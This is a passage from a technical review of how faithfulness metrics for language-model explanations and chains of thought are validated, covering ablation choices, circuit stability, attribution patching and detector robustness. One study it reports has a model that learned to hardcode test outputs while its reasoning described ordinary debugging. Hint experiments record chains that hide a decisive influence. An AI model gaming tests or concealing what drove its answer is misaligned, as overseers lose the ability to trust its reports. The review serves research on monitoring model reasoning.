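The score also depends on how the evaluator averages. The mean of the three percentages is 233%, but dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators gives 8.5 / 8.1, or 105%. Questions 1 and 2 alone average exactly 100%, even though the circuit is wrong by a full unit on each.

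### Six choices in every ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) broke an ablation down into six choices that an evaluator makes. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices in the same way.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, attention heads and feed-forward blocks, neurons, or dictionary features |
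| What to ablate | A component's whole output (a node), one connection between components (an edge), or a full path from input to output |
| What to put in its place | Zero, random noise, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt (resampling) |
| Where in the text | Every token, or only the positions that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
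| Which part of the model | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Their main test case was a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified by hand in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the circuit is supposed to produce "Mary", the indirect object. Wang's team reported a score of 87%. To get it, they ablated nodes outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with average values, and they distinguished between token positions.

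They also used a slightly different formula, which divides the patched value by the clean one without subtracting the corrupted value. On question 1 above, that would give 67% instead of 75%. The difference should be small for this task because the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, which do little to make either of the original two more likely than the other.

Changing the ablation had larger effects. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, scores rose substantially, and the median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at specific token positions. This is awkward because the original circuit consists of edges at specific positions, so that test matches the claim best. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating every token position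 also lowered the scores.

Node ablation and edge ablation can give different scores because node ablation keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, including those the circuit's description omits. Edge ablation also removes these omitted connections. If some of them normally make the model favor the correct name less, removing them would raise the score above 100%.

Even minor details changed the score. It rose as the researchers used more prompts to calculate the average values, and it was higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging, as in the invented example. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

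Some of these disagreements arise because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a compiler had written its weights. For each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every text of that length. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, while replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the edge seem essential. When the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search, three automated search methods recovered it perfectly.

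In a hint experiment, resampling activations from a prompt with a hint for C tests which components carry the hinted letter. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that there is a hint or that the question is multiple-choice. Both methods are valid, but only resampling tests a claim about the letter. An evaluator should choose the ablation that matches the claim, for example by ablating edges if the claim is about edges.

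Copying clean activations into the circuit during a corrupted run lets the clean signal leak out through connections that aren't in the circuit. Running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit prevents this, so it is the stricter test of whether the circuit is enough on its own.

### Finding the same circuit twice

Hardly anyone finds circuits by hand in larger models. Automated methods score every edge and keep the highest-scoring ones, which means that small changes in the scores can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the overlap between two circuits' sets of edges, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

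$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

In one study, researchers ran seven versions of a circuit search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each result with the median circuit. On a task that required completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentioned, changing two settings reduced the overlap to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so they must have shared only three. Their outputs differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of inputs, respectively. Two evaluators using different settings could therefore have reported circuits with few edges in common but about the same apparent support.

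The other very low overlap, 0.071, came from using a different variant of the method on the indirect-object task. The two circuits had nine and six edges and shared one. This is weaker evidence of a problem because both circuits gave the wrong output on at least 69% of inputs, and there's little reason to expect circuits that are usually wrong to overlap.

An evaluator can test how much a circuit depends on the particular questions by using a *bootstrap*, which means drawing a new set of questions from the original set, allowing repeats, and running the search again. Over 100 draws, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56 across models and tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap reaches 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed results reached that threshold.

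This standard may be harsh, because it counts a marginal edge as much as a vital one. When the researchers varied many settings at once in GPT-2, only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. An evaluator could reasonably make claims about that handful while treating the rest as uncertain.

Some of the variation also comes from the model itself. Using exact patching in GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. Better methods could reduce the variation that the approximation adds, but not the variation already present with exact patching.

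Wu and colleagues separate three kinds of variation: between samples of questions, between phrasings, and between individual questions. Their new method, CEAP, reduces the first. It replaces EAP-IG, a popular search that moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ small steps and uses gradients to estimate how much each activation matters. If $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output there, the two scores are

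$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

EAP-IG treats the activation as if it changed equally at every step, whereas CEAP uses the actual changes. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with a gradient of 1 for the first step and 5 for the second. EAP-IG gives $\frac{1}{2}(1+5) = 3$, while CEAP gives $1 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.4$ because the large gradient applies only to the small second change.

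Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks contributions correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG may not. Real transformers are more complicated, but the experiments also favored CEAP. Across two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more. The two methods produced about equally faithful circuits and used similar amounts of compute.

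Variation between phrasings is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. This suggests that the model uses different components for different phrasings of what people consider one task. A circuit that explains one set of prompts may therefore explain new ones poorly. In one case, patching a circuit to encourage plural verbs instead made singular verbs more likely in another sentence.

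Méloux and colleagues found weak evidence for the opposite, that wording matters less than the sample. Circuits from paraphrased datasets had an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for bootstraps. But each search averaged over many prompts, so if the datasets contained a similar mix of phrasings, the averages could agree even though individual phrasings used different circuits. The bootstraps probably also used different underlying data from the paraphrases. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from bootstraps gave the wrong output on 66% of inputs and those from paraphrased prompts on 16%, a large gap for resampling alone to explain.

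Wu and colleagues consider the third kind of variation, between individual questions, largely harmless. Extreme scores mostly occurred when the full model's behaviour hardly changed between the corrupted and clean prompts, as on question 3 above. The absolute gap between circuit and model was smaller on these prompts. This is a good explanation for the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found, but it doesn't apply to a bad score on a prompt where the model's behaviour changed a lot.

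A score that divides by the change in the explanation is unstable when that change is small, which can happen even when a hint changes the answer. It helps to report the absolute gap alongside the percentage.

### When the fast approximation misleads

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so large searches often use *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects from one set of gradients. If patching changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the true effect on the output $M$ and its estimate are

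$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. It fails when the rest of the model responds in a curve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this curvature comes mainly from later parts of the network and not from the patched component. They correct for it by adding a second-order term, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$:

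$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Suppose $M$ rises from about 0 to about 1 along a steep S-shaped curve, $M(a) = 1/(1+e^{-10(a-0.5)})$, and patching moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The true effect is 0.99. But the curve is almost flat at the start, so attribution patching estimates 0.07, and the component looks irrelevant. The correction raises the estimate to 0.39. Splitting the move into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.99.

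The correction also provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

In the S-shaped example, $R$ is about 5, so the correction is about five times as large as the estimate it corrects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its $R$ was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

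In Pythia-410M, a warning threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The warning is therefore better for deciding which components to check than which to discard.

The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

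| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

For Pythia, patching moved the activations so far that a one-step correction overshot and made the error worse. For Gemma, even five steps hardly helped. When the correction fails, the evaluator has to patch the most important components exactly. Causal Faithfulness, which compares patching effects on an answer and its explanation, avoids this problem by using exact patching throughout.

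### New tasks and new models

Trained detectors can also be tested on data unlike their training examples. Shen and colleagues trained CIE-Scorer on one dataset, tested it on another, and divided its F1 by the F1 of a detector trained on the second dataset. The ratio was 0.905 for a detector trained on TruthfulQA and tested on LogicQA. For a detector trained on biomedical questions, it was 1.036 on LogicQA and 0.825 on TruthfulQA.

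These ratios make the detectors look better than their F1 scores do. CIE-Scorer's original F1 on LogicQA was 60.8%, so a ratio of 0.905 means an F1 of about 55%, below the language-model judge's 59.4%. The biomedical detector beat the judge on LogicQA, at about 63%, but did worse on TruthfulQA, at 59% against 67.3%. Most ratios involving the algebra dataset were below 0.5, which on LogicQA would mean an F1 below the 35.4% for random guessing. All the chains came from one model, so the experiment didn't test transfer to another model.

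Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, tested detectors under shifts in task, model and language. They also made pairs of reasoning traces that differed in ways that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as a paraphrase, and counted how often a detector's verdict changed. They retrained each detector from four random seeds to separate the effect of these changes from chance variation in training. Their own detector, SIFT, tracks how hidden states change across layers and steps, and gives no verdict on traces it flags as unfamiliar.

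| Detector | AUROC on familiar data | Lowest AUROC after a shift | Verdicts that changed | Part due to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted cues | 0.82 | 0.59 | 31.0% | 9.3% |
| Edits to the chain | 0.85 | 0.57 | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.79 | 0.62 | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| Combined features | 0.78 | 0.60 | 27.0% | 8.1% |
| Attention stability | 0.77 | 0.48 | 28.2% | 23.2% |
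| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.65 | 10.2% | 2.8% |

All six detectors got worse, and each had its lowest AUROC after a change of language. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that random seeds cause over 80% of the instability, and that researchers should worry less about shifts in the data. Their numbers support this only for attention stability, where seeds account for 82% of the changed verdicts. For the other five detectors, seeds account for 27% to 30%, so the shift matters more than the seed. The figure is exactly 30% for four of those five, which would be a surprising coincidence if the researchers measured each one separately.

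Other results in the preprint are inconsistent too. The overall score it uses multiplies a detector's quality, which is at most 1, by the share of chains the detector judges. SIFT judged 49% of chains, so it couldn't have scored more than 0.49, but the preprint reports 0.72. Multiplying the listed figures gives 0.40, which is lower than all five competitors' scores. One table gives SIFT an AUROC of 0.68 on new models, and another gives an average of 0.58. The preprint also includes results for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, although outsiders can't read those models' hidden states.

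The preprint's three theorems are sound under their assumptions, but they prove less than Mohammad and colleagues suggest. The first adapts Santos-Grueiro's argument about alignment tests to show that a faithfulness detector that sees only a model's responses can't distinguish two models that respond identically, which is true by definition.

The second theorem is more useful. Let $m$ be the distance between a detector's score and its threshold, and suppose that a harmless change to the text moves the score by $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in some irrelevant feature, such as length. Then

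$$P(\text{verdict changes}) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(|m| \leq \gamma|\Delta|\big).$$

The bound includes a factor of one half because the score is equally likely to move towards the threshold or away from it. If the scores' distances from the threshold follow a normal distribution and the change moves scores by half a standard deviation, at least 19% of verdicts will change. An accurate detector can still have many scores near its threshold, so accuracy doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. But the bound is zero if no scores are near the threshold. The proof also assumes that the irrelevant feature is as likely to rise as to fall. Translation could easily make nearly every text longer, and then the bound might not hold.

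The third theorem limits the error rate among the chains that SIFT gives a verdict on. It assumes that the evaluator sets the cut-off using independent examples from the same distribution as the test data. A new task or model breaks that assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the shifts that motivated the study. The guarantee also holds only for very large samples. If a small sample contains no errors, the formula gives an upper limit of zero, even though the true error rate may be higher.

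### Which repeats to run, and how to read them

Few evaluators can afford to vary everything. The repeats in this table run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Repeat | Extra cost | What disagreement probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the score with a different order of averaging, and look at absolute gaps | Almost none | A few questions with small denominators dominate the score. |
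| Resample the questions 100 times | Little, if the evaluator saved the results for each question | There are too few questions, or they mix several kinds of computation. |
| Retrain any probe or detector with other seeds | Little for a small probe | Verdicts depend on luck in training, and averaging several copies may help. |
| Patch the top-ranked and flagged components exactly | One run per component and prompt | The fast approximation ranked them wrongly. |
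| Change what the ablation removes and what replaces it | A new round of runs | The versions test different claims, or the circuit is incomplete. |
| Rephrase the prompts and move the hint | New prompts and a full rerun | The model computes differently, or the metric responds to wording. |
| Try another task, then another model | New data, and perhaps new labels or transcoders | A trained detector learned peculiarities of its data, or the models really differ. |

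The first three checks need so little computing that there is rarely good reason to skip them. The fourth is essential whenever a claim about particular components is based on gradients. An evaluator could stop after the fifth if the claim covers only one model and one fixed set of prompts, but a claim about how the model handles hints in general also needs the sixth.

A disagreement between phrasings is the hardest to interpret, because it could come from a fragile metric or from a model that computes differently on different prompts. The evaluator can start by comparing circuits found on separate samples of the same phrasing. If these overlap by 0.8 on average, while circuits from different phrasings overlap by 0.1, sampling noise can't explain the difference. If the two figures are 0.3 and 0.25, the search is too noisy to show whether the phrasing matters.

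The next step is to test each circuit on new questions in both phrasings, using exact ablation. If the circuit from the first phrasing scores 90% on that phrasing and 20% on the second, while the other circuit scores 25% and 85%, the model very probably relies on different components for the two phrasings. If both circuits score about 85% on both phrasings, the search may just be choosing between explanations that fit equally well. If each circuit fails even on new questions in its own phrasing, the search probably fitted chance features of its sample.

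The same approach works for metrics that don't produce a circuit. If a patching score differs between hints from a professor and hints in the prompt's metadata, the evaluator can split each set of questions in half and score the halves separately. If the two halves of each set get similar scores, and the two kinds of hint still differ under exact patching and under more than one suitable ablation, the evaluator should report a separate score for each kind.

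## Checking the metric against known answers

A metric can beat its controls, give stable results and still measure something other than faithfulness. Checking it directly requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known, but to have those we would need to know the computation behind the answer, which is what the metric is supposed to reveal. Sun and colleagues therefore treat all existing metrics as proxies, because no gold metric exists. The closest thing to an exception is the tiny transformer with compiler-written weights on which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested circuit searches, but nobody can build a large language model that way.

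Evaluators check faithfulness metrics against human labels, causes they plant themselves, models they think they can already rank by faithfulness, and other metrics. Any of these can be wrong.

### Labels from human readers

CIE-Scorer's developers trained and tested their detector on a collection of labelled chains of thought from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The collection contains over 1,000 chains, which four models wrote for questions about logic, general facts, algebra and biology. Two experts first labelled every chain separately, noting their confidence and any steps that made the chain unfaithful. They then discussed the chains they disagreed on or felt unsure about. In a third round, they checked each other's labels against a refined list of warning signs and discarded any case they still couldn't settle.

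The readers' agreement, adjusted for chance, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across subjects, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are very high, but they appear to describe the labels after the discussions, so they are weaker evidence that two new readers would independently reach the same verdicts. Even perfect independent agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right, because both readers would see only the text.

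Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, and they use visible signs of unfaithfulness instead. The most common sign was a skipped step, at about 24%. But the model may have skipped that step in its computation too, in which case the chain is accurate. An explanation can also be unfaithful without showing any visible sign. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one was unfaithful, but it had no gap for a reader to notice.

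The labels also correlate somewhat with whether the answer is correct. The experts labelled 204 of the 393 chains with wrong answers as unfaithful (52%), compared with 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers (23%). A detector that flagged every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful would have a balanced accuracy of 64% without using the reasoning. Models may well be less faithful when they are wrong, but a chain that accurately reports bad reasoning can also look the same as one that misreports good reasoning.

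Labels assigned by reading the chain are a particular problem for white-box metrics. If a chain reads well but a metric correctly detects that the model took a shortcut, the benchmark would count this as a false alarm. The metric would then score lower because of the cases that justify looking inside the model. Matching every label would only show that a metric can reproduce the judgments of careful readers. The labels are more useful for identifying a bad metric, such as one that gives a high score to a chain whose reasoning supports C but whose final answer is B.

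### Causes planted by the experimenter

Experimenters who plant the cause of a model's answer know at least one thing that a faithful explanation must get right. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) planted false facts in copies of a model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made one copy treat her as a researcher and another as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

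A good metric $F$, applied to the first copy $M$, should therefore give the researcher explanation $e$ a higher score than the lawyer explanation $\tilde{e}$. *Diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs that the metric ranks correctly:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(e,\tilde{e}) \in Z} \mathbf{1}\left[F_M(e) > F_M(\tilde{e})\right],$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs. Random scores would give 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. None of the metrics uses activations, but the design would also work for metrics that do. Four of them alter the chain of thought: Early Answering cuts it short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Paraphrasing rewords it. The tasks were fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step questions, so each metric had eight scores across the two models.

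In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, but its score was statistically significantly above 0.5 in only five of the eight tests. No metric achieved this on the multi-step questions. In the version published later that year, Zaman and Srivastava found that Filler Tokens performed best overall, but results varied across tasks and models. The table gives scores from the first version.

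| Metric | Qwen fact-checking, false fact in the prompt | Qwen fact-checking, false fact in the weights | Range over eight tests, false fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.266 to 0.824 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.484 | 0.286 to 0.752 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.478 | 0.509 to 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.493 | 0.318 to 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, post hoc explanation | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.345 to 0.898 |
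| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.405 to 0.599 |

In the main experiments, the researchers planted each false fact by stating it in the prompt. When they edited the model's weights instead, Filler Tokens fell from the best fact-checking score to the worst of the six. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the fact-checking scores under the two methods and conclude that the choice of method doesn't significantly alter the results. But this correlation also includes two yes-or-no metrics that scored close to zero under both methods. Without them, the correlation is about −0.4, so the ranking depends heavily on how the researchers planted the false fact.

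Yes-or-no metrics can score near zero without being worse than guessing, because they often give both explanations the same verdict and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Even a metric that tossed a coin for each explanation would score only 0.25. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, Filler Tokens scored 0.008 in its original yes-or-no form and 0.824 when the researchers used the change in the answer's probability.

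The edit may also fail to plant the fact in the model. To check, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model predicted the text of the faithful explanation better than that of the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogies, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's scores for chains of thought on the analogies were 0.939 with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen. The faithful explanations for the analogies described places as cities, while the unfaithful ones described them as capitals. A metric that reacted only to this wording could score near 1 or near 0 without detecting the planted cause.

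Training can plant a whole strategy instead of a single fact. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) rewarded a small Gemma model for repairing code to pass a set of visible tests. The model learned to write the expected outputs directly into the code. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its chains of thought described ordinary debugging and almost never mentioned hardcoding the outputs. The hardcoded outputs are visible in the finished code, so an evaluator knows what a faithful chain of thought should have disclosed.

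Still, researchers who plant a cause know only that one influence on the model. A metric that detects a crude planted lookup table may also miss the subtler shortcuts that models learn in ordinary training.

### Models in a known order

An evaluator may also know or believe that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. Jia and colleagues added hints to questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A good metric should then rank Qwen higher without using the judges' verdicts.

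They tested metrics based on how information flows from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$. Under these metrics, a faithful chain must be *sufficient* (it determines the answer), *complete* (once the chain is known, the prompt adds little about the answer) and *necessary* (changing the chain changes the answer). To test sufficiency, the evaluator gives the chain to a separate model and measures how uncertain that model is about the answer.

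For the other two properties, the evaluator can use *attention masks*, which stop the answer's tokens from attending to part of the text. One mask hides the prompt, and another hides the chain:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the mask leaves the answer's probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the masked and unmasked probabilities diverge. A large KL-DE suggests that the answer uses information directly from the prompt, and a large KL-Nec suggests that the answer needs the chain.

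Gradients offer an alternative to masks. If $g_t$ is the answer's sensitivity to a small change in token $t$, then

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}.$$

The sufficiency score and both gradient metrics ranked the models in the expected order. KL-Nec ranked them in the wrong order, because hiding the chain changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. This may be because the mask hides the chain but not the hint, so a model that openly follows the hint can still take the answer from it. Jia and colleagues report the right order only for the sufficiency and gradient metrics, which implies that KL-DE also failed.

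KL-DE also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose that hiding the prompt always multiplies the odds of the hinted answer by the same factor, about 0.14. If the model is undecided between two answers, its probability for the hinted one falls from 50% to 12%, and KL-DE is 0.43. If it is 99.8% sure of the hinted answer, the probability falls only to 98.2%, and KL-DE is 0.01, smaller by a factor of 40. In the code-repair experiment, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's uncertainty in a way that was hard to interpret, while Grad-DE changed more smoothly.

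The gradient metrics' result is encouraging but weak, because a metric unrelated to faithfulness would still have an even chance of ordering two models correctly. The models may also differ in ways that affect the score, such as how much they write. Grad-Nec adds up the contributions of all the chain's tokens. If every token contributed equally and the answer's own tokens were ignored, a 200-token prompt would give a Grad-Nec of 0.8 with an 800-token chain and 0.9 with an 1,800-token chain. The order also comes from the judges' reading of the text, so a metric that gets it right has only matched their verdicts on acknowledgement. Other judges would probably give different percentages, but they are unlikely to reverse a gap of 35 points.

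Comparing versions of one model removes some of these differences. In the code-repair experiment, Jia and colleagues trained the Gemma model with four modified methods. Three of them made its chains disclose the lookup table much more often, and the same three lowered Grad-DE. However, the methods work by weakening the direct route from prompt to answer, and one does so by hiding the prompt from the answer during training. Grad-DE measures that route, so it could have fallen even if the chains had not disclosed the table more often.

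### Agreement between metrics

If several metrics measure the same thing, they should improve together. Sun and colleagues tested this with FaithMATE, a framework in which they trained models on one metric and scored them on others. For each question, they sampled several chains and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring one, in some runs by contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one.

Training on a text-based metric raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on Filler Tokens achieved 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning metric itself on science questions, and 79% on logic questions. The gains behind these percentages were only 0.040 and 0.026.

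Some metrics conflicted. Training on Adding Mistakes made the Paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This isn't surprising, since Paraphrasing rewards an answer that stays the same when the chain changes, while the other three metrics reward an answer that changes. A model that ignored its chain would get a perfect score on Paraphrasing and fail the other three.

Sun and colleagues also combined pairs of trained Llama models by adding the changes that training had made to their weights. Combining the models trained on Early Answering and Filler Tokens raised the Early Answering score on science questions to 0.376, from 0.121 for the original model. Separately, the two trained models had scored only 0.148 and 0.167. The Paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040.

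Metrics may improve together for reasons other than faithfulness. Early Answering, Adding Mistakes and Filler Tokens all measure how far the answer's probability falls when the evaluator damages the chain of thought. If training makes a model more confident in its answer before the damage, the probability has further to fall, and all three scores can rise. On the science questions, training also raised accuracy by an average of 6% to 8%, so it changed more than the explanations.

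One published example shows how ambiguous an improvement can be. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, although its reasoning included the claim that a spa might not improve health in general. After training, its reasoning was that rest is healthy and a spa trip provides rest. The second chain of reasoning supports the answer better, but a skilful rationalization would also support it well.

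### Is disagreement an error?

Two metrics can disagree without either being wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, consider three possible reasons for disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share one idea that is too vague to measure and make it precise in different ways. Or they may be trying to measure the same precise quantity but making different errors. Looking for the most accurate metric helps only in the third case.

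They argue that metrics for explanations that point to parts of the input disagree mostly because the explanations are vague. An explanation can be accurate only if its claim is definite, and "because of the hint" could mean either that the hint was enough to produce the answer or that the answer would have changed without it. Two standard metrics test these claims. *Sufficiency*, in a different sense from the one above, measures how far the answer's probability falls when the model sees only the stated reason. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far it falls when the evaluator removes that reason.

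Suppose a prompt contains a hint and two facts that are useful mainly together. With the full prompt, the model gives answer B a probability of 90%. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stated reason | Probability of B with only this reason | Fall (smaller is better) | Probability of B without this reason | Fall (larger is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hint | 60% | 30 points | 80% | 10 points |
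| The first fact | 30% | 60 points | 65% | 25 points |

The hint scores as more faithful on sufficiency, and the first fact scores as more faithful on comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct, so an evaluator has to decide which claim the explanation makes before choosing a metric.

Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument to this kind of explanation and exclude tests that change the model itself, so the argument doesn't directly cover unlearning or chains of thought. Still, it seems to fit the conflict between Paraphrasing and Adding Mistakes, which test different properties of a chain.

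An evaluator could defend almost any bad metric by saying that it answers a different question from other metrics. This defence is much less convincing when two metrics are supposed to answer the same question. KL-Nec and Grad-Nec are both meant to measure whether the answer needs the chain, yet they ranked the same two models in opposite orders. At least one of them was wrong, unless there is a good reason to treat removing the whole chain and changing it slightly as separate questions.

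### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation unfaithful?

The sharpest dispute over what faithfulness means concerns hint experiments, which count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. In later work, Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A transformer carries out many operations in parallel, and a few sentences can't describe them all.

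In tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains omitted the hint, and nearly all did when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares. The chains that omitted the hint were then scored with other metrics. For Llama-3.2-3B, the unlearning metric rated as faithful at least half of the chains it could test. Replacing the chain with dots changed that model's answer in roughly 20% to 40% of cases with the professor hint, and usually in under 20% for the other two models.

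These metrics measure whether the chain affected the answer, and a chain can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. If the model answers B, as the hint suggests, but answers C when dots replace the chain, the chain helped move the model towards the hinted option, and Filler Tokens counts it as faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also rely on their finding that gemma-3-4b-it had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint in at least one of 16 chains. If $c$ out of $n$ sampled chains mention the hint, they calculate this chance for $k$ chains as

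$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For the two Llama models it was below 50%. Extra chains hardly reduced how often metadata and black-square hints went unmentioned, and Zaman and Srivastava regard these omissions as genuine unfaithfulness.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that seldom mentions the hint could score about as high. If each chain has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 89\%$. The score rises with the number of chains sampled, $k$, whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally, but most readers see only one chain. Sampling more chains also doesn't give each chain more room, so it can't show that the model left out the hint to save space.

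Zaman and Srivastava make a more modest claim in the 2026 conference version. They write that they don't consider all chains of thought faithful and argue only that missing hint words don't prove unfaithfulness. This is hard to dispute if faithfulness means that the explanation and the answer share a computation, because a hint can shape an explanation that never mentions it.

The omission is arguably a failure. The experiment keeps only questions on which the model changed its answer to the hinted option, so the hint was usually decisive. Barez and colleagues allow a faithful chain of thought to leave out internal operations, but not causally important factors. Mentioning the hint also takes only a few words, and the models often wrote long arguments for the hinted option.

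Jia and colleagues go further and make completeness a requirement for faithfulness. Their main example of a failure is the silent hint, but their formal definition doesn't quite capture it. A chain that ends with "so the answer is B" contains everything the model needs to write B, so the prompt adds nothing and the chain counts as complete even if it never mentions the hint.

American credit law offers a more useful standard for what an explanation can leave out. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official interpretation of the rules forbids omitting any of them, but doesn't require the lender to describe how or why each factor counted against the applicant. By that standard, a chain of thought may omit how the hint passed through the model's layers, but it must disclose that the hint decided the answer. This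 seems right for anyone who uses an explanation to decide whether to trust an answer.

A developer who only wants to know whether the answer depends on the chain of thought can reasonably ignore whether the chain discloses what influenced the answer. This choice affects which known answers are suitable for checking a metric. To check a metric meant to find concealed influences, an evaluator can plant hints and count every chain that doesn't mention them as a failure. Those labels would mark some correct scores as mistakes if the metric is meant to test whether the answer depends on the chain, so the evaluator would instead need examples in which that dependence is known.
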